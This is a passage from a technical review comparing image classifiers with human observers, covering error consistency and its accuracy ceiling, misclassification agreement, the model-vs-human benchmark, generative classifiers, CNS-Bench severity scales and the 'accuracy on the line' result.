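ResNet-50's EC of 0.068 is more than half the highest value it could have reached. Its accuracy already shows that it clearly differs from people on the cue-conflict images, since it follows texture and so gets most of them wrong. EC also shows that the few images it gets right tend to be ones that people get right too. On the edge drawings, an EC near zero was almost inevitable.

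The silhouettes allow a fairer comparison, and on them CNNs with higher ImageNet accuracy also had a higher EC with people. Geirhos and colleagues took this as a sign that the difference was narrowing. But the ceiling on EC also rises, from 0.19 for a SqueezeNet, the weakest CNN on silhouettes with 24% accuracy, to 0.59 for ResNet-152 with 56%. Some or all of the trend could occur because the better networks' accuracy is closer to people's.

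The same caution applies to shape bias. Training ResNet-50 on Stylized-ImageNet made it follow shape and raised its EC with people on the cue-conflict images from 0.068 to 0.195. But following shape counts as correct on these images, so such training also raises accuracy, which raises the maximum possible EC.

The comparison between networks of equal accuracy is more convincing because the ceiling is the same for both. CORnet-S is a recurrent network, which passes information through some of its layers repeatedly. Its designers modelled it on the primate visual system, and it had led a benchmark of similarity to the brain. On the cue-conflict images, CORnet-S and ResNet-50 both had 18% accuracy. Their EC with each other was 0.711. CORnet-S's EC with people was 0.066, no higher than ResNet-50's, so the brain-inspired design did not make its errors more like people's.

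### Transformers and the choice of a wrong label

In 2021, Tuli and colleagues extended the comparison to transformers by testing four ViTs and one ResNet, all pretrained on ImageNet-21k, on the cue-conflict images. The ViTs had higher error consistency with people than the ResNet did, and also a higher shape bias.

Tuli and colleagues also wanted a measure that, unlike EC, did not depend on overall accuracy. They counted a classifier's errors of each type and divided by its total number of errors, which gives a distribution $p$. They then compared it with the distribution $q$ of people's errors, using the Jensen-Shannon distance:

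$$\mathrm{JS}(p, q) = \sqrt{\frac{D(p \,\|\, m) + D(q \,\|\, m)}{2}}, \qquad m = \frac{p + q}{2}$$

Here $D(p \,\|\, m) = \sum_i p_i \log(p_i / m_i)$ measures how far $p$ is from the average $m$. The distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical and largest if they have no type of error in common.

The class-wise and inter-class distances use different lists of error types. For the class-wise distance, the type is the true class of the misclassified image, so there are 16 types. For the inter-class distance, it is the true class together with the wrong answer, so there are 16 × 15 = 240. Suppose a person and a network each make ten errors, five on cars and five on cats. The class-wise distance is 0, but the inter-class distance is at its maximum if the person mistakes the cars for trucks and the cats for dogs, while the network mistakes the cars for clocks and the cats for ovens.

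The ViTs were again closer to people than the ResNet was by the class-wise distance, but farther by the inter-class distance. Their errors were thus spread over the classes more like people's, but the wrong answers they chose were less like people's. Tuli and colleagues found this surprising. They pointed out that shape bias ignores answers that match neither an image's shape nor its texture, so it cannot show whether those answers resemble people's.

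The inter-class result is less certain than the others. With 1,280 images, even a network that got everything wrong would make only about five errors of each type on average. The comparison also includes only one ResNet, so it can't show how much CNNs differ from one another.

Tuli and colleagues then fine-tuned one ViT and the ResNet on ImageNet pictures that they had rotated, blurred, recoloured, partly covered or otherwise altered. Both networks' shape bias rose, but the ResNet's EC with people fell and the ViT's did not change significantly. A network can evidently follow shape more often without its errors overlapping more with people's.

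### Fifty-two models on seventeen datasets

*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) extended the comparison to 52 models and released the tests as a benchmark called model-vs-human. The benchmark has 17 datasets and 85,120 answers from 90 observers, including 16,000 answers from the earlier cue-conflict, edge and silhouette tests. Twelve datasets contain photographs altered by, for example, adding noise, lowering the contrast or rotating the picture, in most cases in steps. The other five contain sketches, stylized pictures, edges, silhouettes and cue conflicts.

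People saw each picture for a fifth of a second, followed by a patterned mask. This limits how long the brain can process the picture, which makes people more comparable with networks that process it once. People might do better with more time. For each model, Geirhos and colleagues computed error consistency (EC) with every observer at every distortion level, then averaged within and across datasets. They left out the easiest levels and those on which people averaged less than 20% accuracy.

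The models included 24 ordinary CNNs, eight self-supervised networks, five adversarially trained ResNet-50s, five ViTs, nine CNNs trained on larger datasets, and CLIP. The table lists some of them in order of EC.

| Model | Training images | Accuracy | EC with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ViT-B/32 | 400 million, with text | 70.8% | 0.281 |
| BiT ResNet-101x1 | 14 million | 67.2% | 0.252 |
| BiT ResNet-50x1 | 14 million | 65.4% | 0.240 |
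| ResNet-50, strongest adversarial training | ImageNet | 50.1% | 0.240 |
| ViT-L | ImageNet | 70.6% | 0.222 |
| SWSL ResNet-50 | 940 million | 67.7% | 0.211 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 55.9% | 0.208 |
| ViT-L | 14 million | 73.3% | 0.206 |
| SimCLR ResNet-50 | ImageNet, no labels | 59.6% | 0.179 |
| ResNet-50, attack strength 0 | ImageNet | 54.5% | 0.178 |
| Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2 | 300 million | 82.9% | 0.169 |

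Several models matched or exceeded people's accuracy on most of the datasets, but none agreed with people as well as people agreed with each other. Noisy Student, a CNN, had by far the highest accuracy but one of the lower error consistencies.

### Architecture, objective and training data

To separate the influences, Geirhos and colleagues fitted a regression to the ECs of all 52 models with three predictors: transformer or CNN, ImageNet or more data, and supervised or self-supervised training. More data had the clearest effect (p = 0.00003). Transformers also had a higher EC than CNNs (p = 0.02). The training objective had no significant effect on its own, but the effect of more data depended on it (p = 0.006). Together these terms accounted for half of the variation in EC. In a separate regression for accuracy, more data again had the strongest effect, and transformers had no overall advantage.

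Some of these effects are based on few models. Only six of the 52 models were transformers, and one of those was CLIP. All eight self-supervised networks were trained on ImageNet, using a contrastive objective and images alone, so the combined effect of objective and data must come from very few models, most likely CLIP.

Individual comparisons also suggest that more data does not always raise EC. SWSL's ResNet-50 was trained on 940 million images, yet its EC is only 0.003 higher than the ordinary ResNet-50's. Pretraining ViT-L on 14 million images raised its accuracy but lowered its EC from 0.222 to 0.206. ViT-B's EC also fell. The BiT networks improved on the ordinary ResNets, but the amount of data is not the only difference between them.

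The network with attack strength 0 is a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet without adversarial attacks, like the ordinary ResNet-50, so the two differ only in the details of training. Their ECs are 0.030 apart, which shows how much those details alone can change EC. ViT-L and the ordinary ResNet-50 are only 0.014 apart, which is too little to attribute to attention.

Adversarial training had a larger effect. In that series of ResNet-50s, EC rose from 0.178 without an attack to 0.240 with the strongest one, while accuracy fell by four points. The models' errors became more like human errors in this respect, but the same kind of training gave ResNets the lowest RFS on RIVAL10.

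The self-supervised networks had ECs between 0.138 and 0.180, all lower than the 0.208 of the ordinary ResNet-50. The SimCLR networks stood out for their accuracy under noise and low contrast. Supervised networks trained with the same augmentation did equally well, so the accuracy was due to the augmentation, not to learning without labels.

CLIP's lead is harder to explain. The number of images can't be the only reason, because Noisy Student was trained on nearly as many. Better labels don't seem to explain it either. Geirhos and colleagues relabelled ImageNet with CLIP's answers and trained a ResNet-50 on them, but neither its accuracy on the distorted images nor its agreement with people improved much. A CLIP model with a ResNet-50 in place of the transformer did poorly on most of the datasets. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that CLIP's architecture and its training on images with text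 work well only in combination.

### Networks that agree with each other

On the sketches, nearly all the models made errors on the same images, whether they were CNNs or transformers and whether or not they had learned from labels. CLIP and the two SWSL networks were exceptions that came close to the human pattern. Geirhos and colleagues suggested that the models' errors were similar because any network flexible enough to learn the easy cues in a training set will learn them, so its architecture makes little difference. They tested this by comparing the ordinary ResNet-50 with four other networks.

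| EC of ResNet-50 with | Sketches | Stylized | Edges | Silhouettes | Cue conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, another CNN | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| ViT-S | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| BagNet-9, limited to 9-pixel windows | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.44 |

ResNet-50 agreed more with VGG-16 and ViT-S than with a ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet. It agreed least with BagNet-9 on sketches and silhouettes, where BagNet-9 cannot use the outline because it processes only tiny windows of the image.

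Differences in accuracy probably exaggerate the effect of the training data, though. The ordinary ResNet-50 gets only 14% of the edge drawings right. If the version trained on Stylized-ImageNet got 60% right, that difference alone would keep their EC at or below 0.20, even if their errors overlapped as much as possible. On silhouettes, changing the training images hardly lowered EC. The high agreement between ResNet-50 and ViT-S is safer evidence, because a difference in accuracy cannot produce a high EC.

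The ceiling may also explain another pattern in the benchmark. On five datasets (sketches, silhouettes, edges, cue conflicts and blurred images), people were more accurate than most models, and a model's accuracy predicted its EC with people almost perfectly. On the other twelve, the best models were more accurate than people, and more accurate models did not have higher EC with people.

Suppose people get 75% of the images right. A model's highest possible EC with them rises from 0.25 to 0.67 as its accuracy improves from 30% to 60%, then falls from 1 to 0.27 as its accuracy improves from 75% to 95%. As models improve, their EC would therefore tend to rise on datasets where people are more accurate and fall on datasets where models are more accurate, even if nothing else changed about how the models recognise objects. This could also partly explain Noisy Student's low EC.

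### How much of the ranking is noise

The benchmark ranked models by average EC without giving a margin of error for each. Klein and colleagues calculated these margins in 2025 by bootstrapping. From a test with $N$ images, the researcher draws $N$ images at random, putting each one back before drawing the next, so that some appear several times and others not at all. The researcher then computes EC on this new set and repeats the procedure thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form a 95% confidence interval.

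In the example with A and B, the 95% interval for the EC of 0.32 is about 0.25 to 0.38, using a standard approximation. With 160 images and the same proportions, it would be about 0.16 to 0.48. In the model-vs-human benchmark, each step of distortion has between 160 and 640 images. Averaging over steps, observers and datasets makes the final scores much more precise than any single comparison, but Klein and colleagues found that every model's interval still overlapped its neighbour's in the ranking.

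Klein and colleagues also ranked the models again on each of 10,000 bootstrap samples and compared the new rankings with the original. The average Kendall's tau was 0.88, which they read as an 88% chance that two models keep their order. But they define tau as the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, so without ties the chance is 94% and the ranking is more stable than they state. About 80 of the 1,326 pairs among the 52 models would switch order in a typical sample.

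Requiring that two models' intervals not overlap is a strict test for a difference between them. All models were tested on the same images and compared with the same observers, so an unusual sample of images may raise or lower both scores together. An interval for the difference between two models could therefore exclude zero even where their separate intervals overlap. However, the procedure resamples images but not people, and most of the datasets have only four observers, so it is uncertain how much the scores would change with other observers.

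In the reanalysis, people still agree with each other more than any model agrees with them, which was the main finding of 2021. Chance in the choice of images cannot explain this gap, but unequal accuracy can explain part of it. People's accuracies are closer to each other's than to the models', which allows a higher EC between people.

The intervals were also wide for Brain-Score, a benchmark that measures how closely networks resemble the brain and uses the same human answers. Klein and colleagues had to estimate these intervals because Brain-Score does not store the models' answers to individual images. A CLIP model was clearly first, but any of the others in the top ten could have been second. Later studies that used EC, including LAION-C and a 2024 comparison of people and networks on objects in unusual poses, did not report intervals either.

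### EC as a rate of copying

Klein and colleagues also gave EC a more intuitive meaning. Imagine that B copies A's result (right or wrong) on a random share $k$ of the images and is right or wrong independently on the rest, with the same accuracy as A. They then agree on all the copied images and at the chance rate on the others, so

$$c_{obs} = k + (1 - k)\,c_{exp} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \mathrm{EC} = k$$

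Two equally accurate classifiers, A and B, would thus have an EC of 0.3 if B copied 30% of A's results. Real networks don't copy each other, but this copying model makes EC easier to interpret and lets researchers simulate an experiment before they run it.

If the accuracies differ, EC equals $k$ multiplied by a factor that depends on which classifier copies the other. In the example with accuracies of 80% and 70%, the factor is 0.84 if B copies A and 1.11 if A copies B. An EC of 0.32 would then correspond to B copying 38% of its results from A, or A copying 29% from B. The factor is 1 if the classifier being copied has an accuracy of 50%, so Klein and colleagues recommend images on which people are right half the time. Even on those images, the EC between people and a model with 80% accuracy could not exceed 0.40.

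Based on their simulations, they advise testing each classifier on at least 1,000 images that are hard enough to keep accuracy near 75%, and never above 90%. They compromise on 75% instead of the 50% target because people lose motivation when a task is too hard. With 1,000 images, the approximation above gives an interval about 0.12 wide for an EC of 0.5 if both classifiers have 75% accuracy, and about twice as wide if both have 95%.

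Easy tests also bias the estimate. A classifier with 99% accuracy has about a one in five chance of getting every image right in a random sample of 160, and EC on such a sample is 0 by definition. Simulated ECs near perfect accuracy are therefore too low on average, as well as too variable.

### Image generators as classifiers

All the models in the 2021 benchmark were built to tell classes or captions apart. Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, tested three models built to produce images from text: Imagen, Stable Diffusion and Parti. Imagen and Stable Diffusion are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images. To classify an image with either, Jaini and colleagues added noise to it and had the model restore it once for each class, guided by a text such as "A bad photo of a dog". They repeated this at different noise levels and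 chose the class whose restored images were closest to the original. Parti directly gives the probability of an image given each text, so it needs no added noise.

This is far too slow for practical use, but it shows whether a different kind of training leads to different errors. The table gives results on the same 17 datasets.

| Model | Shape bias | Accuracy | EC with people |
|---|---|---|---|
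| Imagen | 99% | 71% | 0.31 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, 80 text templates | 57% | 71% | 0.28 |
| Stable Diffusion | 93% | 69% | 0.26 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, one text template | 80% | 55% | 0.26 |
| ViT-22B, a ViT with 22 billion parameters | 87% | 80% | 0.26 |
| Parti | 92% | 58% | 0.23 |
| ResNet-50 | 21% | 56% | 0.21 |

Imagen had the highest error consistency with people of any model tested, though people agreed with each other considerably more. On the cue-conflict images, the three generators' errors resembled people's more than those of the other models, which mostly resembled each other. Some of this resemblance must come from similar accuracy, since a model that follows shape as people do will also be right about as often as people on these images.

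Imagen and the better CLIP model have the same average accuracy, so accuracy can't explain Imagen's lead of 0.03. But Jaini and colleagues gave no intervals, and the two ordinary ResNet-50s in the 2021 benchmark were just as far apart. Stable Diffusion and Parti scored no higher than CLIP. The generators also differ from the other models in size, training data and input resolution, so this is weak evidence that generative training itself makes errors more humanlike.

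Jaini and colleagues suspected that a model learns to ignore fine texture when it is trained to remove noise. Adding similar noise to a ResNet-50's training images raised its shape bias from 21% to 57% and its EC from 0.21 to 0.24. When they added noise to the test images as well, shape bias rose to 78%, but accuracy fell to 43% and EC to 0.18.

The text templates affected CLIP in a similar way. Using 80 of them instead of one lowered its shape bias from 80% to 57%, but raised its EC with people slightly, from 0.26 to 0.28, and its accuracy by 16 points. The network and its training were the same in both tests.

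## How rankings change as images get harder

Most of the scores so far combine mild and severe distortions. ImageNet-C's corruption error adds up a model's errors over five severities, and the model-vs-human benchmark averages EC over the steps of each distortion. These combined scores can't show whether one model is better on mildly distorted images and another on severely distorted ones.

### Two accuracy curves that cross

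Suppose two models have these accuracies on one type of corruption.

| Severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 84% | 78% | 66% | 48% | 29% | 61% |
| Model B | 76% | 71% | 64% | 54% | 40% | 61% |

A leads by 8, 7 and 2 points at severities 1, 2 and 3, and B leads by 6 and 11 points at severities 4 and 5. Each model's leads add up to 17 points, so the two models tie on both the average and the corruption error. The tie depends on which severities the benchmark includes. Without severity 5, A would lead by 2.8 points on average, and without severity 1, B would lead by 2.

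One remedy is to report the two leads separately. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, did this for networks and people. They drew an accuracy curve for each and measured the area by which people led, $A^{h>m}$, and the area by which the network led, $A^{m>h}$. Dividing by the areas under the two curves, $A^h$ and $A^m$, gives two scores:

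$$\mathrm{HMRI} = 1 - \frac{A^{h>m}}{A^h}, \qquad \mathrm{MRSI} = \frac{A^{m>h}}{A^m}$$

If A were people and B a network, the HMRI would be about 0.94 and the MRSI about 0.06. An HMRI below 1 with an MRSI above 0 means the curves cross. Shen and colleagues tested 7,718 people on 14 corruptions and found that no network matched people over the whole range, though a few were slightly better at some corruption levels.

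Real curves can cross even when the architecture is the same. In *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision*, a very small ViT classified 78.4% of clean images correctly at 384 pixels and 75.5% at 224 pixels. With Gaussian noise, the order reversed, with 30.5% correct at 384 pixels and 40.3% at 224. The study attributes this to the averaging of neighbouring pixels when an image is shrunk. Going from 384 to 224 pixels leaves about a third of the noise energy in each pixel. The reversal is common in the study, but one ViT-B/32 was still more accurate at 384 pixels under noise.

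### Measuring difficulty by human accuracy

Comparing severities across corruption types requires a common scale. ImageNet-C's five severity levels are settings of the programs that corrupt the images, so level 3 blur may not be as hard as level 3 noise. Within one corruption type, a stronger setting may not be harder either. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) tested nine models that answer questions about pictures, and glass blur lowered their accuracy most at its weakest setting.

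Shen and colleagues measured the severity of a corruption by how much visual information it removes from each image, using a standard image-quality formula. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) used human accuracy instead. For 14 of the 17 model-vs-human datasets, they scored each level of each distortion by how far people's accuracy fell below its usual value on undistorted images.

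They first converted each person's accuracy $a$ into a logit, $\ln(a/(1-a))$, because accuracies near 100% bunch together. The score is then Glass's delta, a standard measure of the size of a difference:

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{l}_d - \bar{l}_u}{s_u}$$

Here $\bar{l}_d$ and $\bar{l}_u$ are the average logits on distorted and undistorted images, and $s_u$ is the standard deviation of the logits on undistorted images. $\bar{l}_u$ was 2.14, which corresponds to 89% accuracy, and $s_u$ was 0.28. If everyone gets 70% of the distorted images right, the logit is 0.85 and the score is (0.85 − 2.14) / 0.28 = −4.6. At 50% accuracy the score is −7.6, and at chance level, one in 16, it is about −17. A five-point drop in accuracy lowers the score by 2.7 when it starts from 95%, but by only 0.7 when it starts from 55%.

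Xu and colleagues then fitted a mixture of bell curves to the scores. Four curves fitted best, which gave four levels of difficulty.

| Level | How people do |
|---|---|
| Reference | About as well as on undistorted images |
| Near-OOD | Moderately worse |
| Far-OOD | Much worse, but still above chance |
| Extreme-OOD | At chance |

The comparison with networks leaves out the extreme level, because people's answers there are guesses. On this scale, images with coarse detail filtered out can be as hard as images with fine detail filtered out, although the two look nothing alike.

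The grouping also fits people's mistakes. Xu and colleagues compared which wrong categories people chose for each true category and found that conditions at the same level resembled each other more than conditions with the same type of distortion. Some of this similarity may be artificial, because the method adds half an error to every category's count to avoid zeros, which makes any two conditions with few real errors look alike.

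### Misclassification agreement

EC ignores which wrong label a classifier gives. Xu, Bikakis and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems*, introduced misclassification agreement (MA) to fill this gap. They compare it to marking a multiple-choice exam, where two students who keep choosing the same wrong option may share a misunderstanding. MA uses only the images that both classifiers get wrong:

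$$\mathrm{MA} = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = \sum_i p_i^A\, p_i^B$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of these images on which the two classifiers give the same wrong label, and $p_i^A$ and $p_i^B$ are the shares that A and B assign to class $i$. So $p_e$ is the agreement expected if they chose their labels independently.

In the earlier example of two networks with 80% and 70% accuracy, both were wrong on 120 images. Suppose they gave the same wrong label on 48 of them, so $p_o$ is 0.40. If each network spread its wrong labels evenly over 16 categories, $p_e$ would be 0.06 and MA would be 0.36. If one network instead labeled all 120 images "clock", MA would be 0, no matter how often the other network also answered "clock".

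MA is unreliable on easy images because observers share few errors on them. If two observers each get 10% of 160 images wrong, they share at most 16 errors.

EC can be high while MA is low, as Xu and colleagues found when they compared people with each other on images with very low contrast. People evidently agreed on which images were too faint to recognise but made different guesses about what they showed.

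### CNNs on harder images, ViTs on the hardest

Xu and colleagues compared 31 models with people: 13 CNNs, nine networks they class as ViTs, and nine vision-language models, such as CLIP. For each model, they averaged its EC and MA with people, then divided the result by the average of EC and MA between people. A ratio of 1 would mean a model agrees with people as well as people agree with each other.

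At the near level, CNNs and vision-language models had higher ratios than ViTs. At the far level, ViTs and vision-language models had higher ratios than CNNs. All the differences were significant (p < 0.01). No model came close to the agreement between people at either level. One passage in the paper's introduction reverses the order of CNNs and ViTs, but the abstract, results and discussion all match the order given here.

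Some distortions were exceptions. When a filter removed fine detail, ViTs had a higher EC with people than CNNs even at the near level, which fits the evidence that many CNNs depend more on fine detail. At the far level, the CNNs' EC was close to zero with this filter and with noise, but they remained competitive under low contrast.

Unequal accuracy could produce part of the reversal, because dividing by the agreement between people doesn't remove the ceiling that unequal accuracies put on EC. The accuracies below are invented, but they follow the trend in the study, where ViTs often did very well on easier images and CNNs' accuracy fell sharply on some of the hardest.

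| | People | CNN | ViT | Highest EC, CNN with people | Highest EC, ViT with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near level | 80% | 85% | 95% | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Far level | 50% | 15% | 40% | 0.30 | 0.80 |

With these accuracies, the CNN could easily have the higher EC at the near level and the ViT at the far level, even if both recognised objects in equally human ways. Accuracy does not cap MA in this way, so MA gives the reversal some independent support. At the near level, CNNs had a high MA with people under noise, while ViTs did not. At the far level, CNNs had a very low MA on every distortion.

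The makeup of the groups is a bigger problem. The CNN group contains VGGs, ResNets, DenseNets and one Inception network, which are all older designs than the ViT, and it has no ConvNeXt. EfficientNet is a CNN but is in the ViT group. The groups also differ in training data. The CNNs and most of the ViTs were trained on ImageNet alone, EfficientNet on a larger dataset, and the vision-language models on large collections of captioned images. The result therefore applies to older CNNs, and the vision-language models may lead because of their training data.

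A comparison within the vision-language group avoids some of this. OpenAI trained some CLIP models with ResNets, which are CNNs, and others with ViTs. Xu and colleagues report that the CNN-based models, like ordinary CNNs, were more humanlike at the near level than at the far level. This suggests that architecture contributes to the pattern.

Each condition also had only four observers, so the agreement between people comes from six pairs. Geirhos and colleagues, who collected the answers, defend testing a few people thoroughly in a laboratory because they could control timing, screen and viewing distance better than in an online study. Four people are probably enough to place most conditions on the difficulty scale. If people vary as much on distorted images as on intact ones, the standard error of a score is 0.5, on a scale that runs to about −17. The agreement between these four people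 is a less certain guide to how much people in general agree.

### Do related networks err alike?

Xu and colleagues also asked whether networks of the same family resemble people in the same way. They listed each model's EC and MA with people on every distortion and measured the distance between each pair of lists. They then ran a permutation test, shuffling the family labels to see how often models in the same family would look as similar by chance.

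| Comparison | Near level, p | Far level, p |
|---|---|---|
| CNNs, ViTs and vision-language models | 0.001 | < 0.0005 |
| Families of CNN, such as VGG and ResNet | 0.005 | < 0.0005 |
| Families of ViT, such as the original ViT and Swin | 0.336 | 0.057 |
| Families of vision-language model | 0.014 | 0.005 |

The clustering is clear for CNNs but not significant for ViTs. Xu and colleagues suggest that design changes within the ViT family lead to more varied errors. The test was also weaker for ViTs, because only the four original ViTs and the three Swins had relatives in the study, giving nine related pairs compared with 18 among the CNNs. The ViTs' p-value at the far level was 0.057, close to the usual threshold.

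The ranking is less certain than its p-values suggest because the CNNs cluster together. The test treated the 13 CNNs as independent cases, but four VGGs that behave almost alike provide little more evidence than one. Models in the same family also tend to share a training recipe, and the researchers say they can't tell whether architecture or training makes them similar.

### Pictures with more and more snow

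Distortions such as filtered frequencies rarely occur outside the laboratory. Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) studied severity with more natural changes in *CNS-Bench*. They used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make series of pictures in which a nuisance, such as snow or a painting style, grows stronger step by step while the object and layout stay roughly the same.

To control the amount of snow, they trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of changes $\Delta\theta$ to the generator's parameters $\theta$ that makes its pictures snowier. They then applied the changes at an adjustable scale $s$:

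$$\theta(s) = \theta + s\,\Delta\theta$$

They trained a separate adapter for each of 100 ImageNet classes and 14 nuisances (eight styles and six kinds of weather or dust). They used six scales, from 0 to 2.5 in steps of 0.5, and switched the adapter off for the first quarter of generation, which fixes the layout.

A strong adapter can destroy the object in a picture, and a classifier should not lose points for missing an object that is no longer there. Dünkel and colleagues therefore ran four automatic checks on each picture. Two measured how well it matched a text naming the class, and two measured how similar it was to the version at scale 0. A picture failed if two checks flagged it. They kept 192,168 of the 420,000 pictures. People inspected 300 of the kept pictures and found three that did not show the right class.

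The scale is less exact than the formula suggests. An automatic measure of the nuisance rose in only 73% of steps from one scale to the next. People could clearly identify the nuisance in 24% of pictures at scale 1 and in 84% at scale 2.5.

There is some evidence that the pictures resemble real shifts. Training a ResNet-50 partly on them raised its accuracy on the renditions in ImageNet-R from 27.3% to 37.6%, but lowered its accuracy on ordinary photographs by two percentage points.

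### Failure points

A failure point is the smallest scale at which a classifier gets a picture wrong. If a classifier recognises a fox at scales 0, 0.5 and 1 but not at 1.5, its failure point for that series is 1.5, even if it is right again at 2. The failure points for many pictures show whether a classifier fails gradually or all at once.

Failures accumulated gradually as snow increased, but with the cartoon style, many networks failed abruptly at scale 1.5. Dünkel and colleagues suggest that the images may look enough like comic books at that scale to be classified as "comic book", which is an ImageNet class. With the painting style, DeiT3, a ViT with a newer training recipe, failed gradually, while ConvNeXt's failures rose sharply at 1.5.

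The painting style also changed the ranking. The original ViT lost less accuracy than the other architectures at low scales and more at high scales. With the cartoon style, the order stayed the same at every scale. Rankings also changed when Dünkel and colleagues applied ImageNet-C's contrast corruption at seven strengths, so these changes are not limited to generated images.

Two models counted as different if their one-sigma confidence intervals did not overlap. This is a lenient standard, because independent estimates for two equally good models would differ that much about 16% of the time. The curves also show accuracy lost, as relative CE does, rather than accuracy itself.

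Accuracy itself can cross too. The table gives accuracy averaged over all 14 nuisances.

| Scale | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 93% | 93% | 92% | 89% | 85% | 79% | 89% |
| DeiT3-B | 91% | 91% | 90% | 88% | 84% | 79% | 87% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 87% | 87% | 87% | 86% | 85% | 82% | 86% |

CLIP is 6 points behind ConvNeXt-B on the easiest images and 3 points ahead on the hardest, though its average is lower. The filter used to select the images may have favored CLIP, because three of its four checks used CLIP's own features or its matching of images with text. This possible bias does not affect the comparison between ConvNeXt-B and DeiT3-B, where ConvNeXt-B's lead shrinks from 2 points to zero as images get harder.

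### VMamba, transformers and CNNs

Dünkel and colleagues conclude from relative corruption error, which subtracts each model's errors at scale 0, that state-space models are more robust than transformers and CNNs. Ranking by total error gives a different winner. Both columns show errors relative to AlexNet, and lower is better.

| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Total error | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
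| ConvNeXt-B | 83.8% | 0.359 | 0.686 |
| VMamba-B | not listed | 0.371 | 0.574 |
| DeiT3-B | 83.7% | 0.396 | 0.610 |
| ResNet-152 | 81.7% | 0.498 | 0.790 |
| ViT-B/16 | 76.8% | 0.569 | 0.926 |

VMamba-B loses the least accuracy as the nuisance grows, but ConvNeXt-B makes the fewest errors. *CNS-Bench* states that modern transformers outperform modern CNNs at all severities, but this too is true only of relative error, since DeiT3-B's average accuracy never exceeds ConvNeXt-B's. In a supplementary analysis, Dünkel and colleagues used each network's accuracy at scale 0 to estimate how accurate it should be on the shifted images, and ConvNeXt did better than DeiT3 relative to these estimates.

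VMamba's result comes from a single network of one size. Malik and colleagues found a similar advantage in labeling every pixel of a corrupted scene, where the two smaller VMambas did better than Swins of the same size. But Du and colleagues found that making VMamba larger helped relatively little against common corruptions, so its rank may change with model size as well as corruption severity.

Training made a larger difference than the choice between the three best architectures. DeiT3-B and ViT-B/16 have nearly the same architecture and trained on the same ImageNet photographs, but their relative errors are 0.610 and 0.926. Pretraining ViT-B/16 on ImageNet-21k lowered its error to 0.722. Dünkel and colleagues say that learning without labels helps even more than extra data, but this is true of only some methods. MoCo v3, a contrastive method, reached 0.669, while MAE, which learns by filling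 in hidden patches, reached 0.732. DeiT3-B, which trained with labels on ImageNet alone, did better than both.

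## Choosing a model for a known deployment

Someone choosing a classifier for a particular job may not need to compare error patterns. Across many distribution shifts, a model's accuracy on the new images is closely correlated with its accuracy on the clean test set, so the model that does best on the clean test set is usually also the best one for the job.

### When clean accuracy is enough

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, tested more than 3,000 trained models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to vision transformers, on ordinary test images and on images from a shifted source. They plotted the two accuracies on a probit scale, which replaces an accuracy $p$ with $\Phi^{-1}(p)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This stretches the ends of the scale, so going from 98% to 99% covers about eleven times the distance of going from 50% to 51%.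 On many shifts the models then lay close to a straight line:

$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{shift}) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{clean}) + b$$

On ImageNetV2, the line accounted for 99.6% of the variation among 219 models. It fitted almost as well for satellite images from later years (98.4%) and for CIFAR-10 pictures with added fog (99.0%). Training a model for longer, changing its size or giving it more images of the same kind moved the model along the line but not away from it.

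Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) fitted such a line to 50 ImageNet models in *Agreement-on-the-Line* and got $a = 0.946$ and $b = -0.309$ for ImageNetV2. The table applies this line to the five networks from Pinto and colleagues' comparison, some of which may have been among the 50.

| Network | Clean accuracy | ImageNetV2, from the line | ImageNetV2, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 85.5% | 75.6% | 75.4% |
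| Swin-B | 84.7% | 74.5% | 74.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 86.3% | 76.6% | 76.8% |
| Swin-L | 85.8% | 75.9% | 76.7% |
| ViT-L/16 | 84.4% | 74.1% | 74.3% |

The line's predictions are all within 0.8 points, even though the networks include a CNN and two kinds of transformer. For photographs like those in ImageNetV2, knowing a network's architecture barely improves a prediction made from its clean accuracy.

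Miller and colleagues show how a line can arise in a simple case. Suppose the images of two classes form round clouds of points, centred on $\mu$ and $-\mu$, with spread $\sigma$. A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ has accuracy $\Phi(\theta\cdot\mu / \sigma\|\theta\|)$. Now let the shift multiply the centres by $\alpha$ and the spread by $\gamma$, and also push the centres a distance $\beta$ in a random direction $\Delta$. Then

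$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{shift}) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{clean}) + \frac{\beta\,\theta\cdot\Delta}{\gamma\sigma\|\theta\|}$$

In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to $\theta$, so the last term almost vanishes. The remaining terms give a line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$, which is the same for every classifier. The argument requires the classifier's weights to be unrelated to the direction of the shift. Pretraining on images that resemble the new ones can violate that condition and put a model above the line.

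### Effective robustness

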